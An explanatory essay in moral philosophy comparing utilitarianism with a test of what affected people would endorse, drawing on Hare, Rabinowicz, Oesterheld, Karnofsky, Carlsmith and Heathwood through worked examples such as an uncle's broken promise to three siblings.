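# Acting as people would endorse or making the world best: preference satisfaction and utilitarianism compared

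## The two questions and the terms they use

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one whose outcome contains the greatest total welfare, counting everyone's welfare equally. Jeremy Bentham set it out clearly in the eighteenth century, and as Broome recounts in *Modern utilitarianism*, it dominated practical moral philosophy in the English-speaking world until the 1970s. Another way to judge an act, the endorsement test, is to ask the people it affects whether they would approve of it over the available alternatives. The two are easy to confuse, since doing what people would approve of and making the world go well sound like the same thing.

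A hospital case shows how the two questions differ. A doctor's unconscious patient has an infection that needs intravenous antibiotics. The patient left no instructions, but she avoided needles and injections while she was well. Phillips and Wendler (2014), in *Clarifying substituted judgement*, use this case to work out how relatives should choose for people who can no longer choose for themselves. This report adds a common hospital problem, a shortage of beds. The ward has only one free, and a man downstairs needs it too.

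The doctor can ask which outcome is best. He then has to consider everything that follows from treating the patient or not, including whether she recovers or dies, what her family goes through, and what happens to the man downstairs. Or he can ask which act the patient would endorse. She is the authority on that, but she is silent, so he has to infer the answer from what he can learn of her life. Perhaps she would refuse the drip, or perhaps she would be appalled at the idea of dying over a dislike of needles.

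Similar questions arise in medical law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes two standards for people who decide on a patient's behalf. Under Substituted Judgment they reconstruct what the patient would have wanted, and under Best Interests they do what would be good for her. The orthodox legal view puts Substituted Judgment first for anyone who was once able to decide. In England and Wales, however, according to the official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the decision-maker applies an objective test of best interests, not a test of what the person would have wanted, but must still consider the person's past wishes, beliefs and values.

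In practice the two standards often agree, because much of what is good for a person is getting what she values. But both concern only the patient, whereas the utilitarian question also covers the man downstairs. Much confusion comes from switching between "best for her" and "best overall" as if they meant the same thing.

### What utilitarianism claims

Utilitarianism combines three claims. The first is about acts: of those available, one should do the act with the best outcome. Philosophers call this consequentialism, and they often speak of ranking possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could go. The next says what makes an outcome good, namely welfare, which is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The last says how to get from many people's welfare to one ranking: add it up. In Broome's notation, if g1, g2, g3 and so on stand for each person's welfare, the goodness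 of the outcome is

G = g1 + g2 + g3 + …

Suppose the drip is worth 30 units of welfare to the patient and the bed is worth 40 to the man downstairs. If nothing else is at stake, the utilitarian doctor gives him the bed, even though the patient arrived first and nobody compensates her for her loss. The philosopher John Rawls objected that a single person can sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later, but a gain to one person does not make up for a loss to another.

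Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams divide the theory in much the same way. *Human Welfare*, a London Review of Books review of the collection they edited, reproduces their description of utilitarianism as a "welfarist consequentialism" that simply adds up individual welfare. *Types of Utilitarianism* lists impartiality as a fourth element. The sum above already includes impartiality, since every g has the same weight, but the endorsement test has no built-in equal weighting.

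### Preferences, satisfaction and theories of welfare

A preference here is a person's wanting things to be one way rather than another. It is satisfied when things are the way the person wants, whether or not the person knows it or feels pleased. The word "satisfaction" can misleadingly suggest a feeling, and Broome complains that economists sometimes make this mistake. He gives the example of a parent who prefers that her children prosper after her death. If they do, her preference is satisfied, even though she is no longer alive to feel anything.

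The case of the unconscious patient shows how the three usual theories of welfare differ. According to hedonism, Bentham's view, welfare is pleasure and the absence of pain. The patient will not feel the needle, so it does not reduce her welfare. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) sets out the preference theory, according to which a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. If the patient wanted no needle in her arm, even one she couldn't feel, that counts against treatment, and the doctor must weigh it against whatever she wanted more, such as staying alive. Objective-list theories hold that at least some things are good for a person whatever her attitude to them. If health or friendship is on the list, the patient can benefit from it even if she has stopped caring about it.

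Liberty Fund's *Utilitarianism* illustrates the difference between pleasure and preference with a man who enjoys shaving off other people's eyebrows and finds a coma patient alone. She will feel nothing, her eyebrows will grow back, and nobody will ever tell her. Adding up pleasure therefore gives no reason to stop him. But people keep their preferences while they are unconscious, and most people strongly prefer that strangers not do this to them. The act can therefore be wrong under a theory that counts preferences, if her preference is stronger than his. If he wanted to shave her eyebrows enough, though, his preference would still outweigh hers.

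Most defenders of the preference theory appeal to idealised preferences, which are what a person would prefer under improved conditions such as full information and sound reasoning. Few count every want as it stands, because people sometimes want things out of haste or false belief.

Preferences are also hard to count. Philips, in *Preference Satisfaction and the Good*, compares a rural gardener who has few preferences and satisfies most of them with an urban professional who has many more and satisfies more of them but a smaller share. He argues that theorists who treat welfare as preference satisfaction cannot say who is better off, because they have never said what counts as one preference. Heathwood describes a way round this, which is to ask which whole life the person most wants to lead. The answer can differ from the one counting gives, since someone may prefer a life with less preference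 satisfaction in it. Asking for one verdict on a whole life seems a little like asking for endorsement.

### Adding preferences and asking people

Preference utilitarianism keeps all three utilitarian claims and measures welfare by how far people's preferences are satisfied. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, describes it as the view that an action is morally good if and only if it maximises overall preference satisfaction. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, gives a toy example with two inhabitants of an otherwise empty universe. Chris cares only about building domino towers, and Dorothy cares only about preventing them. If Dorothy's concern is twice as strong as Chris's, the towers should not go up. Chris's preference counts in proportion to its strength, but nobody asks him whether this is a fair way to treat him.

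The endorsement test instead considers which of the available acts each affected person would approve of. An example from Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, shows the difference. A teacher wants to cycle to a meeting on a fine day, but two students who are waiting for him want him to drive. His preference for cycling has strength +4, and theirs have strengths −3 and −2. The sum is −1, so according to preference utilitarianism he should drive. The endorsement test gives one yes and two noes to cycling. If his preference had strength +6, the sum would be +1 and preference utilitarianism would favor cycling, but the endorsement test would still give one yes and two noes.

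With the original numbers, cycling wins if the teacher weighs his preference against each student's separately, 4 against 3 and then 4 against 2. The students prevail only when their preferences are added together, 5 against 4. Consulting people one at a time can therefore give a different result from adding their preferences together, even when everyone agrees about how strong each preference is.

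The endorsement test needs a rule for turning several answers into one decision. Preference utilitarianism has such a rule but needs a common scale to apply it, and Broome reports that people's preferences seem to provide no basis for comparing intensities between people. That difficulty led a great many economists to give up utilitarianism.

### Where the rival view comes from

No canonical text sets out "preference-satisfaction ethics" as a rival to utilitarianism. Anyone examining the position has to assemble it from work on the golden rule, consent and informed desire, none of which contains quite the view described here.

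The golden rule is the oldest of these ideas. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule* gives its familiar wording as "Do unto others as you would have them do unto you." A philosophical chapter also titled *The Golden Rule* ties it to consent, saying that we should treat others only as we consent to being treated in the same situation. A doctor applying the rule asks himself what he would accept, so if he doesn't mind needles, he may learn nothing about a patient who does. The endorsement test depends instead on what the person affected, here the patient, would endorse.

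The moral philosopher R. M. Hare dealt with this by having the decider imagine having the other person's desires and character as well as her circumstances. Hare thought that someone who did this for everyone involved would arrive at preference utilitarianism. Rabinowicz uses the cycling example to show a gap in that argument. Tomasik more bluntly calls preference utilitarianism "basically the Golden Rule". Both sides appeal to the Golden Rule, so it does not on its own favour the endorsement test over its rival.

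*What We Could Rationally Will* (Parfit 2002) discusses Kant's idea that it is wrong to treat people in any way they cannot possibly consent to. The Kant scholars Christine Korsgaard and Onora O'Neill take this to require giving people the chance to say yes or no. Read strictly, that requirement leaves a doctor no permissible way to treat an unconscious patient, who cannot have that chance. Parfit doubts that this reading captures Kant's view. He also points out that people can rationally consent even to coercion. For example, most of us would vote for a law that forces everyone, including ourselves, to pay taxes.

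In his later book *On What Matters*, he instead defended the principle that it is wrong to treat people in ways to which they would not have sufficient reasons to consent. Consent, in his sense, is the attitude that you would let the other person act this way if the choice were yours, so even a silent patient can consent. The principle still differs from the endorsement test, since what she has reason to accept may not be what she would in fact accept. *The Superfluity of Hypothetical Consent* (2010) discusses an objection to both. If a treatment is wrong because it would hurt her for no benefit, that already explains why it is wrong, and her hypothetical refusal adds nothing to the explanation. A defender of the endorsement test has to find cases where her verdict itself helps explain why a treatment is right or wrong.

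Sobel (1998), a consequentialist, gives the closest statement of the rival view in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*. He asks how morality could take a person into account in a way that she herself endorses, and answers that it should promote what she, when informed, wants promoted for her sake, which may not be her welfare. She might prefer saving 10,000 acres of rain forest to an important boost to her career, without supposing that the forest does more for her own life. Sobel would let her moral weight count toward saving the forest. He doesn't go as far as the endorsement test, though, since he still aggregates her chosen concerns with everyone else's and grants that she need not endorse being taken into account this way.

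### Standards and methods

A standard of rightness, which defines what makes an act right, is different from a method of deciding, which is a way of choosing what to do. Broome illustrates the difference with promises. A utilitarian who judges each act directly by the theory may adopt a firm rule of keeping promises, because having the rule does more good than not having it, and still hold that keeping some particular promise was wrong. Similarly, a utilitarian hospital might tell its doctors to do whatever each patient would endorse, on the grounds that this policy produces the best results. Its doctors would then act as the endorsement test requires, but the reason for the policy would be utilitarian.

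Phillips and Wendler make a similar argument from the patient's side. Relatives are usually told to make the decision the patient would have made if competent. Phillips and Wendler regard this as a useful rule of thumb for promoting the life the patient valued, which takes priority when the two conflict. If she regularly misjudged risks, relatives do not respect her by repeating the mistake she would probably have made, and how much her avoidance of needles matters depends on why she avoided them. In studies they cite, relatives predicted patients' choices only slightly better than chance when the scenario involved a large change in health. Given the distinction between the rule and its purpose, these results count against prediction as a method but do not show that the patient's endorsement has no bearing on which treatment is right.

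### Six points at which the approaches can part

With the terms in place, utilitarianism and the endorsement test can disagree about the following.

1. What comes up for judgement. Utilitarianism ranks outcomes and reads the right act off the ranking. The endorsement test asks about the act, and a patient may mind how the doctor treated her as well as how she fared.
2. Which wants count. She has a dislike of needles, a wish to live, hopes for her children and perhaps views about rain forests. Some of her wants are years old. Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, argues that each of the main positions a preference utilitarian could take on past preferences creates new problems.
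3. What the judge knows. The doctor could consult the patient as she was, poor grasp of risk included, or a version of her with idealised preferences.
4. When she judges. Her answer before the illness may differ from her hindsight approval, given after she has lived with the results. Chwang defends consent that comes after the act, arguing that selective memory is no worse a problem than the wishful thinking that can spoil consent beforehand.
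5. How several judgements combine. Utilitarians add. Someone who collects endorsements might count votes, give each person a veto, or look for the act that nobody has strong grounds to reject.
6. Who has a say. The man downstairs has as much at stake as the patient. Utilitarians also count animals, whose welfare can enter a sum although no one can ask them for a verdict, and some acts determine which people will ever exist to be asked.

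## When asking people about acts gives the same answer as ranking worlds

Side by side, the two rules look almost identical. Let a be an act. Let v1(a) be how good the resulting world is for the first person it affects, v2(a) how good it is for the second, and so on for n people. The utilitarian rule is to choose the act with the highest value of

V(a) = v1(a) + v2(a) + … + vn(a)

Now let e1(a) be how strongly the first person endorses the act, with a minus sign if she objects to it. Of the ways to combine several people's endorsements, adding up their strengths comes closest to utilitarianism. The rule is then to choose the act with the highest value of

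E(a) = e1(a) + e2(a) + … + en(a)

Suppose an uncle has promised to take three siblings, Ruth, Peter and Nina, to the seaside, but could spend the money on a skiing trip instead. Ruth and Peter would like that much more, but Nina has a broken leg and would have to stay at home. This example ignores the uncle's own wishes.

| | Ruth | Peter | Nina | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | 6 | 5 | 5 | 16 |
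| Break it | 9 | 9 | 0 | 18 |
| Break it, with objections to the breach | 7 | 7 | 0 | 14 |

If the siblings care only about the holiday they get, both rules favour skiing by 18 to 16. But suppose Ruth and Peter also object to their uncle breaking his word, and this lowers each one's endorsement of skiing by 2. The skiing holiday is as good as before, so its V is still 18, but its E falls to 14. A utilitarian uncle would then take them skiing, while an uncle who adds up endorsements would take them to the seaside.

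Ruth still prefers skiing, by 7 to 6, and so does Peter, by 7 to 5, so a majority vote would still choose skiing. But their combined gain from skiing, which was 7 before they objected, is now only 3, less than Nina's loss of 5.

### The conditions for agreement

The two rules are sure to pick the same act if each person's endorsement is tied to the value of the outcome for that person by

e(a) = k × v(a) + c

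where k is a positive number that is the same for everybody and c is a constant for each person, since some people approve of things more readily than others. E is then just V multiplied by k, plus a constant, so whichever act comes top on one comes top on the other. The objections to the breach spoil this because they depend on what the uncle does and not on what anyone gets.

Even when people judge acts only by their results, the two methods can disagree, because people may care about results for others. Suppose nobody minds the broken promise, but Ruth and Peter each care about Nina's holiday half as much as she does. Her 5 at the seaside then adds 2.5 to each of their endorsements, and keeping the promise wins by 21 to 18. If v measures welfare, as most utilitarians intend, this is a real disagreement. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons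 of Well-being*, hold that a preference theory of welfare should count only self-regarding preferences, which leaves out concerns like Sobel's rain forest. A utilitarian who counts every preference, self-regarding or not, also gets 21 and agrees with the siblings.

Using the constant k requires the common scale that, on Broome's account, preferences don't seem to provide. If Nina's numbers were doubled, her seaside holiday would count for 10 and the promise would again win by 21 to 18. Yet doubling them leaves her ranking of outcomes unchanged, and Greaves and Lederman find no obvious feature of two people's separate rankings that connects them. Hedonists can at least look for similar brain states. V and E both add across people, so both need the common scale, and the endorsement test doesn't avoid this need by asking people directly.

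Both methods also have to use the same information. If Ruth wrongly expects to get only 6 out of skiing, the endorsements for breaking the promise sum to 15 and the seaside wins, although the skiing trip would have been worth 18.

Preferences have to stay fixed as well. Zinke points out that we can satisfy a preference by changing the facts to fit it or by changing the preference to fit the facts. The uncle might persuade Nina that she likes staying at home, and she comes to value it at 5. The total for skiing is then 23 by the preferences she ends up with and 18 by the ones she started with. Either rule can use either set, but both must use the same set to guarantee the same answer.

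Finally, the same people have to exist whichever act is done. Someone who would exist only if the act were done can have a good life in that world, but has no opinion about the act in the world where it isn't done. Rabinowicz notes that when the population is fixed, it doesn't matter whether utilitarians maximise the total or the average.

### Counting the breach as part of the outcome

A utilitarian can reply that the last row of the table describes the outcome properly. The world in which the uncle goes skiing is also one in which he broke his word to three children, and a ranking of worlds can take that into account. If Ruth and Peter don't want to live in such a world, v falls by 2 for each of them, as e does, and the two rules agree again.

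Whether a utilitarian can say this depends on his theory of welfare. A hedonist thinks the breach matters only if it changes how someone feels. If Ruth lies awake over it, her welfare should have been scored below 9, but if she disapproves and feels no worse, her objection doesn't affect the total. An objective-list theorist could put honest dealing on the list, but then the breach would make things worse for the siblings even if none of them minded it, so the total would match their endorsements only by luck.

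Preference utilitarians are best placed to make the reply, since people can have preferences about anything, including how others behave. But they disagree about what has value. In the debate between Österberg and Rabinowicz, as McNaughton and Garrard (1996) describe it, Österberg's version of the theory values the satisfaction of people's preferences, while Rabinowicz's values the things they prefer. The broken promise can count under either version, but Rabinowicz's is closer to how Ruth sees it. She objects to her uncle's breaking his word, and would probably find it odd to be told that the problem was her frustrated preference.

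The answer also depends on which preferences count. If only self-regarding ones do, Ruth's objection to a broken promise to her may qualify, but her objection on Nina's behalf probably doesn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, Hare left this question unresolved. He sometimes wrote only of people's interests, but he inclined towards giving weight to all preferences, including those about a neighbour's sexual or dietary habits, which may never affect the person who has the preference. This has awkward results. Suppose Ruth and Peter don't mind the breach at all, but a neighbour who disapproves of skiing on Sundays objects by 3. Breaking the promise now totals 15, so the neighbour's objection decides where the children spend their holiday. Excluding it requires a restriction on which preferences count, but the obvious one, counting only self-regarding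 preferences, may also exclude much of what Ruth objects to.

If a utilitarian accepts all this and counts every objection to an act as making the outcome worse, the two rules agree by definition, and utilitarian advice can no longer conflict with what people endorse. That is a large loss, because utilitarians have often used their theory to criticise what people endorse. A utilitarian who thought the siblings were being sentimental about promises could no longer use his theory to tell them so, because he would already have counted their sentiment against the act they objected to.

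Counting Ruth's objection as part of her ranking of worlds also loses some of what she may have meant, which is that her uncle shouldn't break his word for the sake of a better holiday. Her objection becomes something a good enough holiday can outweigh. If skiing were worth 12 each to her and Peter, breaking the promise would win by 20 to 16, even with both their objections fully counted. Adding up endorsements has the same effect, so anyone who wants a refusal to block an act, and not merely count against it, has to allow vetoes instead of adding.

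### Oesterheld's formula

Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, takes the world-ranking rule about as far as it will go without anyone being available to ask. He writes it for a cellular automaton, a toy universe made of cells that each hold one of a few values and change step by step according to a fixed rule. Nothing in such a universe comes labelled as a person, so the rule has to find the preferences before it can add them. He proposes to maximise

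Σ(i) Σ(str@i) Σ(u) P(u | str@i) × u(h)

Here h is a complete history of the universe, and u is a possible goal, which assigns a number to every history. The term str@i means that a particular pattern of cells (a "structure") exists at time step i, and P(u | str@i) is the probability that this structure has u as its goal. The inner sum runs over all possible goals and gives the structure's welfare. The outer sums add the welfare of every structure at every time step.

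The probabilities come from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis given evidence:

P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) × P(u) / P(str@i)

P(str@i | u) is the probability that a roughly rational agent wanting to achieve u would have chosen this structure, so a goal becomes more probable when the structure is unusually good at advancing it. Almost everything raises entropy, for example, so the fact that a structure raises it doesn't show that the structure wants to. P(u) is the goal's prior probability, and Oesterheld suggests giving simpler goals higher priors. For a meaningless arrangement of cells, the most likely goals are ones that rate all histories the same, and these don't affect which history ranks highest.

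Since u rates whole histories, it already covers the acts in them. Ruth's u can assign a lower number to the history with the broken promise than to one that is otherwise just as good for her. The formula is therefore an exact version of the theory that counts the breach as part of the outcome. But it gives her verdict no special standing. Oesterheld mentions asking an organism what it would do as a way to predict its behaviour, and the answer is only evidence about its goals.

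This precise formulation leaves several problems open. Oesterheld says he has not solved the problem of comparing people, since u and 2u represent the same preferences but 2u counts for more in the sum. The probabilities are ultimately subjective, and the infinite sums may have no finite value or may depend on the order of addition. Summing over time steps also means that a preference counts again at every moment someone holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same issue for Hare. If a preference counts double when two people hold it for a day, it seems arbitrary not to count it double when one person holds it for two days. But then a wish that someone held for decades and has since abandoned could outweigh what she wants now.

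### Hare's argument from other people's places

If Hare's version of the golden rule really leads to preference utilitarianism, as he thought, the agreement between the two approaches is no accident.

An early version of Hare's argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from *Freedom and Reason* (1963), concerns debt. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison debtors. B can consistently decide to imprison A. But if he says that he *ought* to, he commits himself to a principle by which C ought to imprison him too, and he is unlikely to accept that. The argument is meant to work even if B owes nobody anything, because the principle would still apply to him if he were in A's position. Hare admitted that a "fanatic" who believes debtors deserve a hard time could escape the argument, since he might be willing to go to prison himself.

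*Moral Thinking* (1981) is more ambitious. Applied to the uncle, and still leaving his own wishes aside, the argument goes like this.

1. To judge that he ought to break the promise is to prescribe breaking it, which for Hare is a way of preferring that it happen.
2. Moral prescriptions are universal. This one also covers imaginary situations in which the uncle has changed places with each of the siblings and has that sibling's circumstances, character and desires.
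3. If he fully knows what he would prefer in an imaginary situation, he must now have a preference about that situation with the same direction and strength. The philosopher Allan Gibbard named this principle conditional reflection.
4. He therefore acquires three preferences about breaking the promise. Ignoring objections to the breach, they are +3 from Ruth's place, +4 from Peter's and −5 from Nina's.
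5. All three preferences are now his own, so he balances them as he would balance any conflicting wishes. The result is +2, and he breaks the promise.

Hare hoped to deal with the fanatic by treating ideals the same way. An ideal counts as one more preference, weighted by the strength and number of the preferences it would satisfy.

Conditional reflection is open to doubt. Rabinowicz observes that if I had a sadistic disposition I would want to cause pain, but knowing this doesn't make me want to cause pain in the case where I am a sadist. Hare held that the principle follows from the meaning of "I", because thinking of someone as me already involves taking his side to some extent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy challenges this with the example of Napoleon. If imagining myself as Napoleon commits me fully to what he wanted, I cannot honestly prescribe that all men like him be defeated.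 Hare needs a weaker commitment, in which Napoleon's wishes get some weight but no more than anyone else's, and it is unclear how the meaning of "I" could imply exactly that.

The main objection is to the balancing. Rabinowicz calls it the No-Conflict Problem and credits it to Schueler and Persson. When I am torn between two wishes about this afternoon, acting on one frustrates the other. But the uncle's preferences are about three different imaginary situations, so there is no conflict for the balancing to resolve. If he takes Ruth and Peter skiing, he doesn't frustrate his wish about what should happen if he were Nina, because he isn't Nina.

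Hare answered that a moral judgement has to be the same for every position, so the uncle should take one of his preferences and see whether it survives being extended to all of them. This works for two people. With more, it has the same problem the cycling teacher had when he weighed his students' wishes one at a time. Nina's 5 outweighs Ruth's 3 and then Peter's 4, so the uncle keeps the promise, though the sum favours breaking it. Persson suggested that the decider pretend not to know which position is his and treat them all as equally likely. That gives an average of +2/3 and the utilitarian answer, but Hare wanted no pretence in moral reasoning. Rabinowicz adds that if we only pretend to accept the premises, we only pretend to accept the conclusion we draw from them.

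Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg tried another repair. The uncle must end up with the same preference x for every position, changing his existing preferences as little as possible. The answer depends on how he measures change. With ordinary straight-line distance, x is the average, as utilitarians would want. With "city-block" distance, which adds up the changes, x is the middle value when there are three people. With a measure that counts only the largest single change, x is halfway between the extremes. For the siblings, the three measures give these results.

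| How the uncle measures change | Results only (+3, +4, −5) | With objections (+1, +2, −5) |
|---|---|---|
| City-block distance | +3, break | +1, break |
| Straight-line distance | +2/3, break | −2/3, keep |
| Largest change only | −1/2, keep | −3/2, keep |

So the utilitarian result depends largely on the choice of distance measure, which Hare's premises don't supply. Rabinowicz also finds the result puzzling because straight-line distance gives extra weight to large departures from any one person's preference. This looks like a concern for fairness, and utilitarians are not supposed to care how fairly satisfaction is spread. He says he doesn't know how to resolve the puzzle.

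He also reports a suggestion from Daniel Elstein that avoids measuring distance. The uncle extends all three preferences to every position at once, treating each as one consideration among others. Each position then contains a conflict, +3 + 4 − 5, and balancing gives the sum, +2. However, the uncle must grant at the start that each person's preference is a reason, in proportion to its strength, whichever position he occupies. A critic who thinks that gains to Ruth and Peter cannot make up for Nina's loss has little reason to grant that.

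Hare also largely assumed that the strengths of different people's preferences can be compared. Someone who imagines being in others' places and prefers being Ruth on skis to being Nina at the seaside has already compared the two. Greaves and Lederman defend the idea that people can have such preferences, but doubt that they provide the scale needed to compare strengths between people. A theory built on them must sometimes override people's preferences about their own lives, leave a great many comparisons unsettled, or accept other odd claims about how preferences make lives better.

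Daskal (2019), in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, concludes that Hare's argument doesn't establish utilitarianism. He defends a restricted version that still limits which moral judgements people can make and could form part of a longer argument for utilitarian conclusions. Even if Hare's argument fully succeeded, it would still differ from the endorsement test, because the uncle forms his own preference by imagining Nina and never has to find out what she says.

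### Karnofsky's appeal to hindsight

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, connects approval and utilitarianism differently, by using expected approval to choose an ethical theory and then using that theory to choose acts. In *Future-proof ethics* (2022), he looks for an approach to ethics whose decisions will still look good after a great deal of moral progress. The relevant approval is that of later generations, or of the decision-maker after more thought and learning, so it need not come from anyone the act affected.

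Karnofsky begins by pointing out that people relying on common sense have at various times endorsed wife-beating, slavery and denying women the vote. He thinks our intuitions reflect the prejudices of the people around us, so he would rather derive his views from a few principles that he can examine closely. One is that ethics should be based on the needs and wants of others. He takes a result by the economist John Harsanyi to show that this leads to some form of utilitarianism, with consistent weights for comparing any two benefits. Another principle is that every being capable of pleasure and suffering counts. He cites Bentham as suggestive evidence, since Bentham supported equal rights for women, the abolition of slavery and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts well before most people did.

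He considers this the most credible candidate he knows of, but he does not endorse it without reservation. It implies that sparing enough people a speck of dust in the eye is worth more than saving a life. The person who would die has little reason to approve of that, though perhaps later generations will come to.

Many readers objected that moral views simply change, and that each age calls the changes that led to its own views progress. Karnofsky replies in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time* that he counts as progress only changes the reader would consider improvements, for instance because they come from better knowledge and reasoning. He therefore isn't deferring to whatever people happen to think in 2200, but his definition makes the claim about utilitarianism harder to assess. The claim is true by definition if improvement means becoming more utilitarian. If improvement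 means knowing more and reasoning better, the claim is a prediction about where that leads, and someone who expects it to lead to a stricter view of promises has about as much evidence for the opposite prediction.

Moral realists, who believe in objective moral truths, had a different complaint. They care about future approval only so far as it tracks what is right. Karnofsky doesn't think morality is objective, but he still cares what a more reflective version of himself would say. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Moral progress vs the simple passage of time*, a reader worried that "what sounds good and feels good" might stop being a good guide once a whole society worked hard at producing it. Karnofsky answered that he was asking what his future self would think after certain kinds of activity, and had never planned to defer to that self. His answer helps only if one can specify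 those activities without choosing them because they lead to the desired view.

The historical evidence is weak, as Karnofsky more or less concedes. Utilitarians may have been ahead of their time for reasons other than utilitarianism. James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian judge and utilitarian, wrote a book attacking John Stuart Mill's arguments for liberty and the equality of the sexes. Mill is much better remembered, perhaps partly because his side won.

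Karnofsky also follows some non-utilitarian rules of personal conduct, such as keeping his word. He applies utilitarianism where it doesn't conflict with those rules, as in deciding where to donate. He would presumably tell the uncle to take the children to the seaside, even if another choice had a higher total.

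## What people want and what is good for them

When Ruth and Peter cared about Nina's holiday as well as their own, the siblings' combined preferences favoured the seaside, but their total welfare favoured skiing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith builds a dilemma out of conflicts like this. Someone who wants to help others impartially can promote their welfare, but then he will sometimes do what none of them want. If he promotes whatever they want instead, he may end up helping sadists get what they want.

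Carlsmith starts with two rankings of possible worlds for each person. One shows how much she would prefer each world on idealised reflection, and the other shows how good each world is for her. Both can be written as a number for each person, but they differ whenever someone isn't selfish. If Bob's sister suffers and he never hears about it, his own life goes no worse, yet he would still prefer a world in which she didn't suffer. What Bob would prefer is also roughly a matter of fact about him, whereas someone has to judge what is good for him by deciding what he should want for his own sake.

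In Carlsmith's first case, a benefactor can either send him on a luxury cruise or raise by 5% the chance that humanity one day creates a utopia, which he will never see. He asks for the utopia, and says he would be extremely annoyed to get the cruise instead, supposedly for his own sake. A utilitarian would also choose the utopia, because it would benefit everyone who lived in it. So the case counts only against the idea that helping Carlsmith means promoting his welfare.

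His other case involves just two people. Sally wants pleasure for herself, and Bob mostly wants pleasure for Sally too.

| | Sally's pleasure | Bob's pleasure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five units each | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Nine units for Sally | 9 | 0 | 9 |

A hedonistic utilitarian gives them five each rather than nine for Sally and none for Bob, since 10 is more than 9. Now suppose three-quarters of Bob's concern is for Sally's pleasure and a quarter is for his own. He then values the equal split at 5 and nine for Sally at 6.75, and he would prefer nine for Sally as long as more than five-ninths of his concern was for her. Adding up their preferences also favours nine for Sally, by 15.75 to 10. Both of them would endorse that option, so it passes the endorsement test however one combines their verdicts. The hedonistic utilitarian therefore overrules everyone the act affects, whereas the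 uncle's choice divided the siblings, so somebody lost out either way.

### The charge of imposing one's will

Sally and Bob know the facts, have thought it over, and would still choose nine for Sally. Only the person claiming to help them prefers the equal split. Carlsmith objects that this benefactor is imposing his own will and fails a kind of golden rule test. Carlsmith refers readers to Paul Christiano on that idea.

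Sobel makes a similar complaint with the example of a waiter. A customer orders salad. The waiter asks what she would want if health didn't matter, she says ice cream, and he brings her ice cream on the grounds that she said she wanted it. A utilitarian treats someone in much the same way when he asks what she wants, leaving aside her concern for other people and rain forests. He would even have to tell a woman alone on a desert island, whose choices affect nobody else, that she is morally obliged to pursue her own welfare over what matters most to her.

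Carlsmith thinks the charge is more serious if no values are objective. Someone who believes that pleasure is objectively good for people can say that he is following a fact about Sally and Bob. He may still be wrong to override them, but this is an ordinary argument about paternalism. Carlsmith writes mainly from the standpoint of subjectivism, on which what a person ought to value ultimately depends on her own idealised preferences. A subjectivist has no such fact to appeal to, so he has to decide for himself what counts as good for other people. Carlsmith compares him to Johnny Appleseed, an American famous for planting apple trees, giving farmers apple trees when they would rather have cherries, simply because he likes apple trees. In another example, a grandmother buys Billy a wildflower guide when he wants an Xbox. If neither of them is objectively right about what is good for Billy,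 they just want different things, and the grandmother gets her way because she has the money.

Subjectivism removes Granny's justification, but it doesn't give Billy's wishes any special authority. If no values are objective, nothing obliges a benefactor to give people what they want. Someone who buys Billy the Xbox is acting on his own preference that people should get what they ask for, just as Granny is acting on what she happens to value.

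Granny can also point out that Billy would rather have the wildflower guide than nothing. Most theories of welfare can meet this lower standard, since it is hard to see how pleasure or friendship could be good for someone entirely indifferent to it, but they don't always do so. Carlsmith has talked to people who think that, ignoring side effects, they are morally obliged to push him into a machine that would give him pleasurable experiences and trap him there against his will.

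A benefactor could avoid all this by promoting everything a person would want on reflection, whether or not it is good for her. Carlsmith finds this idea appealing, but several kinds of want seem to deserve less weight or none.

### Sacrificing one's own good

The philosopher Mark Overvold described a father who wants above all to send his four sons to an expensive college. His only real asset is a life insurance policy, so he arranges his own death to look like an accident. The sons graduate and live happily. If the best life for someone is whichever life he most prefers with full information, the father did what was best for himself and sacrificed nothing. This view implies that nobody who acts voluntarily and knows the facts can ever sacrifice anything.

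Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, answers that preference theorists should compare the father's two lives by how many of his desires are satisfied and frustrated within each, allowing for their strength, rather than by which life he prefers. In the longer life he feels guilty about the college for a time, gets over it, and then has years of satisfied desires. That life can be better for him even though he prefers the other one.

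One might object that anybody who vividly understood which life would satisfy more of their desires would prefer that life. Heathwood points out that people avoid the dentist even though they know they will regret it. He also imagines an evil genius who offers a good Samaritan a choice between two lives. In one, she lives decadently and enjoys it while everyone else is miserable. She chooses the other, in which she toils and hates it while everyone else flourishes.

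Smaller sacrifices are harder to explain, because the person doesn't lose years of future satisfaction. In 2011 Heathwood considered Alice, who spends Friday night at a soup kitchen when she badly wants to go dancing. He argued that at the disco she would have formed new desires, such as to hear the song that was playing, so dancing might still have satisfied her more. If not, he thought, it was no longer clear that she had sacrificed anything.

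Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, takes the problem more seriously. Two friends both long for the last slice of pizza. One says she is full and lets the other have it. She craves the slice all evening but never regrets her choice. She got what she most wanted, so the theory seems to imply that she is better off for giving the slice away.

Heathwood solves this by distinguishing two senses of "want". In the behavioural sense, people want whatever they are disposed to choose. In the other sense, they want what genuinely attracts them. Someone can therefore tell a friend, without contradicting herself, that today she wants to do what the friend wants and not what she herself wants. Heathwood holds that only genuine attraction matters to welfare. The woman was attracted to the pizza and wanted to give it away only in the behavioural sense, so she did make a sacrifice.

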